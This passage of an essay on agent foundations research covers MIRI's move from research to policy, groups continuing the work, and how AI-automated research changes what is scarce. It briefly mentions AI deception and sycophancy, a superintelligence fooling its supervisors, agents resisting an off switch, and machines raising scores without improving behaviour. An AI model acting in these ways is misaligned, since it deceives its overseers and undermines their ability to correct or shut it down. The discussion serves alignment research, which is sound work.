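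In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed quickly enough without such a halt. MIRI had polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Encrypted computation took longer than that, 12 years, to get from a solution in principle to its first wide use, and most of MIRI's research problems didn't yet have a solution in principle.

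The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to work independently. In its newsletter for that month, MIRI praised the team's work and explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such research producing significant results in time.

This was a judgement about time, and it doesn't imply that the theory was wrong or useless. A commenter on the newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop supporting research that people could complete during one. A MIRI staff member, who personally thought the team was a net benefit, replied that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The question is still a good one, because if governments halted AI development for 20 years, the main reason for dropping the research would disappear. A funder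 who thinks a long pause is likely should therefore value this research more than one who expects no pause.

A note to MIRI's strategy update recorded one dissent from the new priorities. The dissenter thought MIRI was better suited to research than to public campaigns, and wanted it to use its experience with agent foundations to develop theory that regulators could draw on. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee gave a personal view that the agent foundations team had been a "slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI. MIRI (2025) described two main teams, for communications and governance, and a small amount of in-house alignment research. By autumn 2026 the newest posts on MIRI's website were about public warnings and policy.

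### Who works in this way now

Others have continued the work. Several of the results described earlier date from 2025, including theorems by Demski and colleagues on when an agent leaves its own design unchanged, by Wentworth and Lorell on concepts that survive a change of model, and by Wyeth and colleagues on agents that predict their equals. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* discusses Dovetail, a research group that also studies the mathematics of AI agents.

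Kosoy leads a team called CoRAL. In her learning-theoretic agenda, she looks for mathematical guarantees about what an agent can learn and how well it will then act, and she tries to account for limits on computation from the start. ALTER (2026), an Israeli non-profit that handles part of the team's administration, reports that CoRAL has funding until about the end of 2027. The money comes from Open Philanthropy and two British public bodies, the AI Security Institute and the research agency ARIA. In April 2026 Kosoy published *Stringological sequence prediction I*, on the same general task that Solomonoff studied.

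The AI Security Institute also works on debate, and its chief scientist, Irving, helped invent the method. The prover-estimator theorems are among the clearest results of this work, but they require an opponent that nobody has a practical way to construct.

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, starts with trained neural networks instead of ideal agents. One problem it works on is estimating the probability that a network will produce an output so rare that tests would almost never show it. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several methods on small language models. The best ones searched for inputs that would cause the rare output. Methods that extrapolated from the numbers inside the network did worse but still beat random testing. The experiment was small, but one of Dewey's doubts doesn't apply to it, because the problem concerns the kind of system that companies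 build.

Researchers who study ideal agents find that doubt harder to answer. In a 2025 discussion, one of them said he wanted a theory that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. A critic replied that he would like to see such predictions, and that the field's persistent failure to connect its ideal models with real systems made him doubt the models were relevant. The field also has no agreed test of success. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (Altair, 2025) contrasts science, where a theory has to match observations, with mathematics, where a theorem only has to follow from axioms, and places the field fully in neither.

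To find out whether someone else would do the work, a funder can start by counting projects. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 29 research agendas that address goals generalising wrongly outside training, 26 that address a superintelligence fooling its supervisors, and only 6 that address corrigibility. This suggests that corrigibility is much less crowded, though the counts don't show how many people work on each agenda or whether they use theory or experiment. A researcher can also ask what they are good at. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, a theorist says he thinks an additional person would usually do more good by slowing AI down, but he stays with theory because he believes his own advantage lies there.

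### What automated research changes

Dewey and MIRI estimated how long human researchers would take. In autumn 2026, AI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication and found a strongly polynomial method for linear programming, after decades of human effort on both. People had already stated exactly what a solution to each problem would have to do.

AI can also make progress on alignment when the target is clear. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

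AI did much worse at judging which research was worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. If each pair counts once, random guessing would score at least that high about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

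These results suggest that stating problems precisely is becoming the limiting step. If machines can quickly solve precisely stated problems, people can contribute most by turning vague worries into such problems. This would make Soares's strategy more valuable than it was in 2015, because it aimed to turn Class 2 problems into Class 1 problems, which are taking less work to solve. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 newsletter had already argued for keeping this kind of research ready for a period when AI could help with it.

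Yudkowsky made a related point in a 2016 email, which Soares printed with his reply to the reviewers. He wrote that the world benefits mainly from "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open". His example was an AI's off switch. At first people only joke that holding it might be dangerous. They make progress when they see that nobody knows how to make an agent indifferent to whether the switch is pressed. They can then look for an unbounded solution, and much later for one that works with real machine learning. Armstrong's first proposal for such an agent failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress, because anyone who knew how it failed would know what to fix.

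Some open problems in alignment are mathematical questions that are almost ready to give to a machine, such as whether the theorem by Demski and colleagues about self-modification holds under weaker assumptions, or how quickly a logical inductor can learn for a given running time. Christiano's goal inference problem isn't ready, because it requires a "reasonable" account of what a person wants and nobody has defined "reasonable". An AI could propose a definition, but a proof checker couldn't confirm that it was the right one.

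One reason to doubt that people should therefore concentrate on stating problems is that stating and solving are often the same work. MIRI arrived at the logical induction criterion through failed attempts to combine two earlier methods, rather than by writing it down first and then looking for an algorithm to satisfy it. If machines make such attempts much faster, they should also make it easier to find the right problem statements, which may then not stay scarce for long. *TASTE* is only weak evidence against this, because choosing between two finished proposals is different from improving a definition after seeing a proof fail.

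An exact problem also doesn't have to come from theory. The agents in Anthropic's experiment had scores to improve, and nobody needed a mathematical definition of deception to produce those scores. People who believe experiments are enough can take this as support, since they could turn many more worries into measurements for machines to work on. The danger, as with the breakable scoring box, is that machines that search harder will find more ways to raise a score without improving the behaviour it is meant to measure.

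Proofs don't guarantee practical methods either. The new bound on matrix multiplication, for example, has not produced a faster program for matrices of realistic size. If proofs become easy to produce, alignment could end up with many more unbounded solutions that nobody can run. AI might also speed up the work of making solutions practical, as its success with measurable failures suggests, but finding proofs was only one of many obstacles behind the long delays in earlier cases.

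Soares's third filter kept only problems that we couldn't safely hand to a machine. This matters more as machines do more of the research. If an AI chooses the definition of a safe successor and proves that its own successor satisfies it, a proof checker can find a mistake in the proof, but somebody still has to decide whether people should trust a successor that meets the definition.
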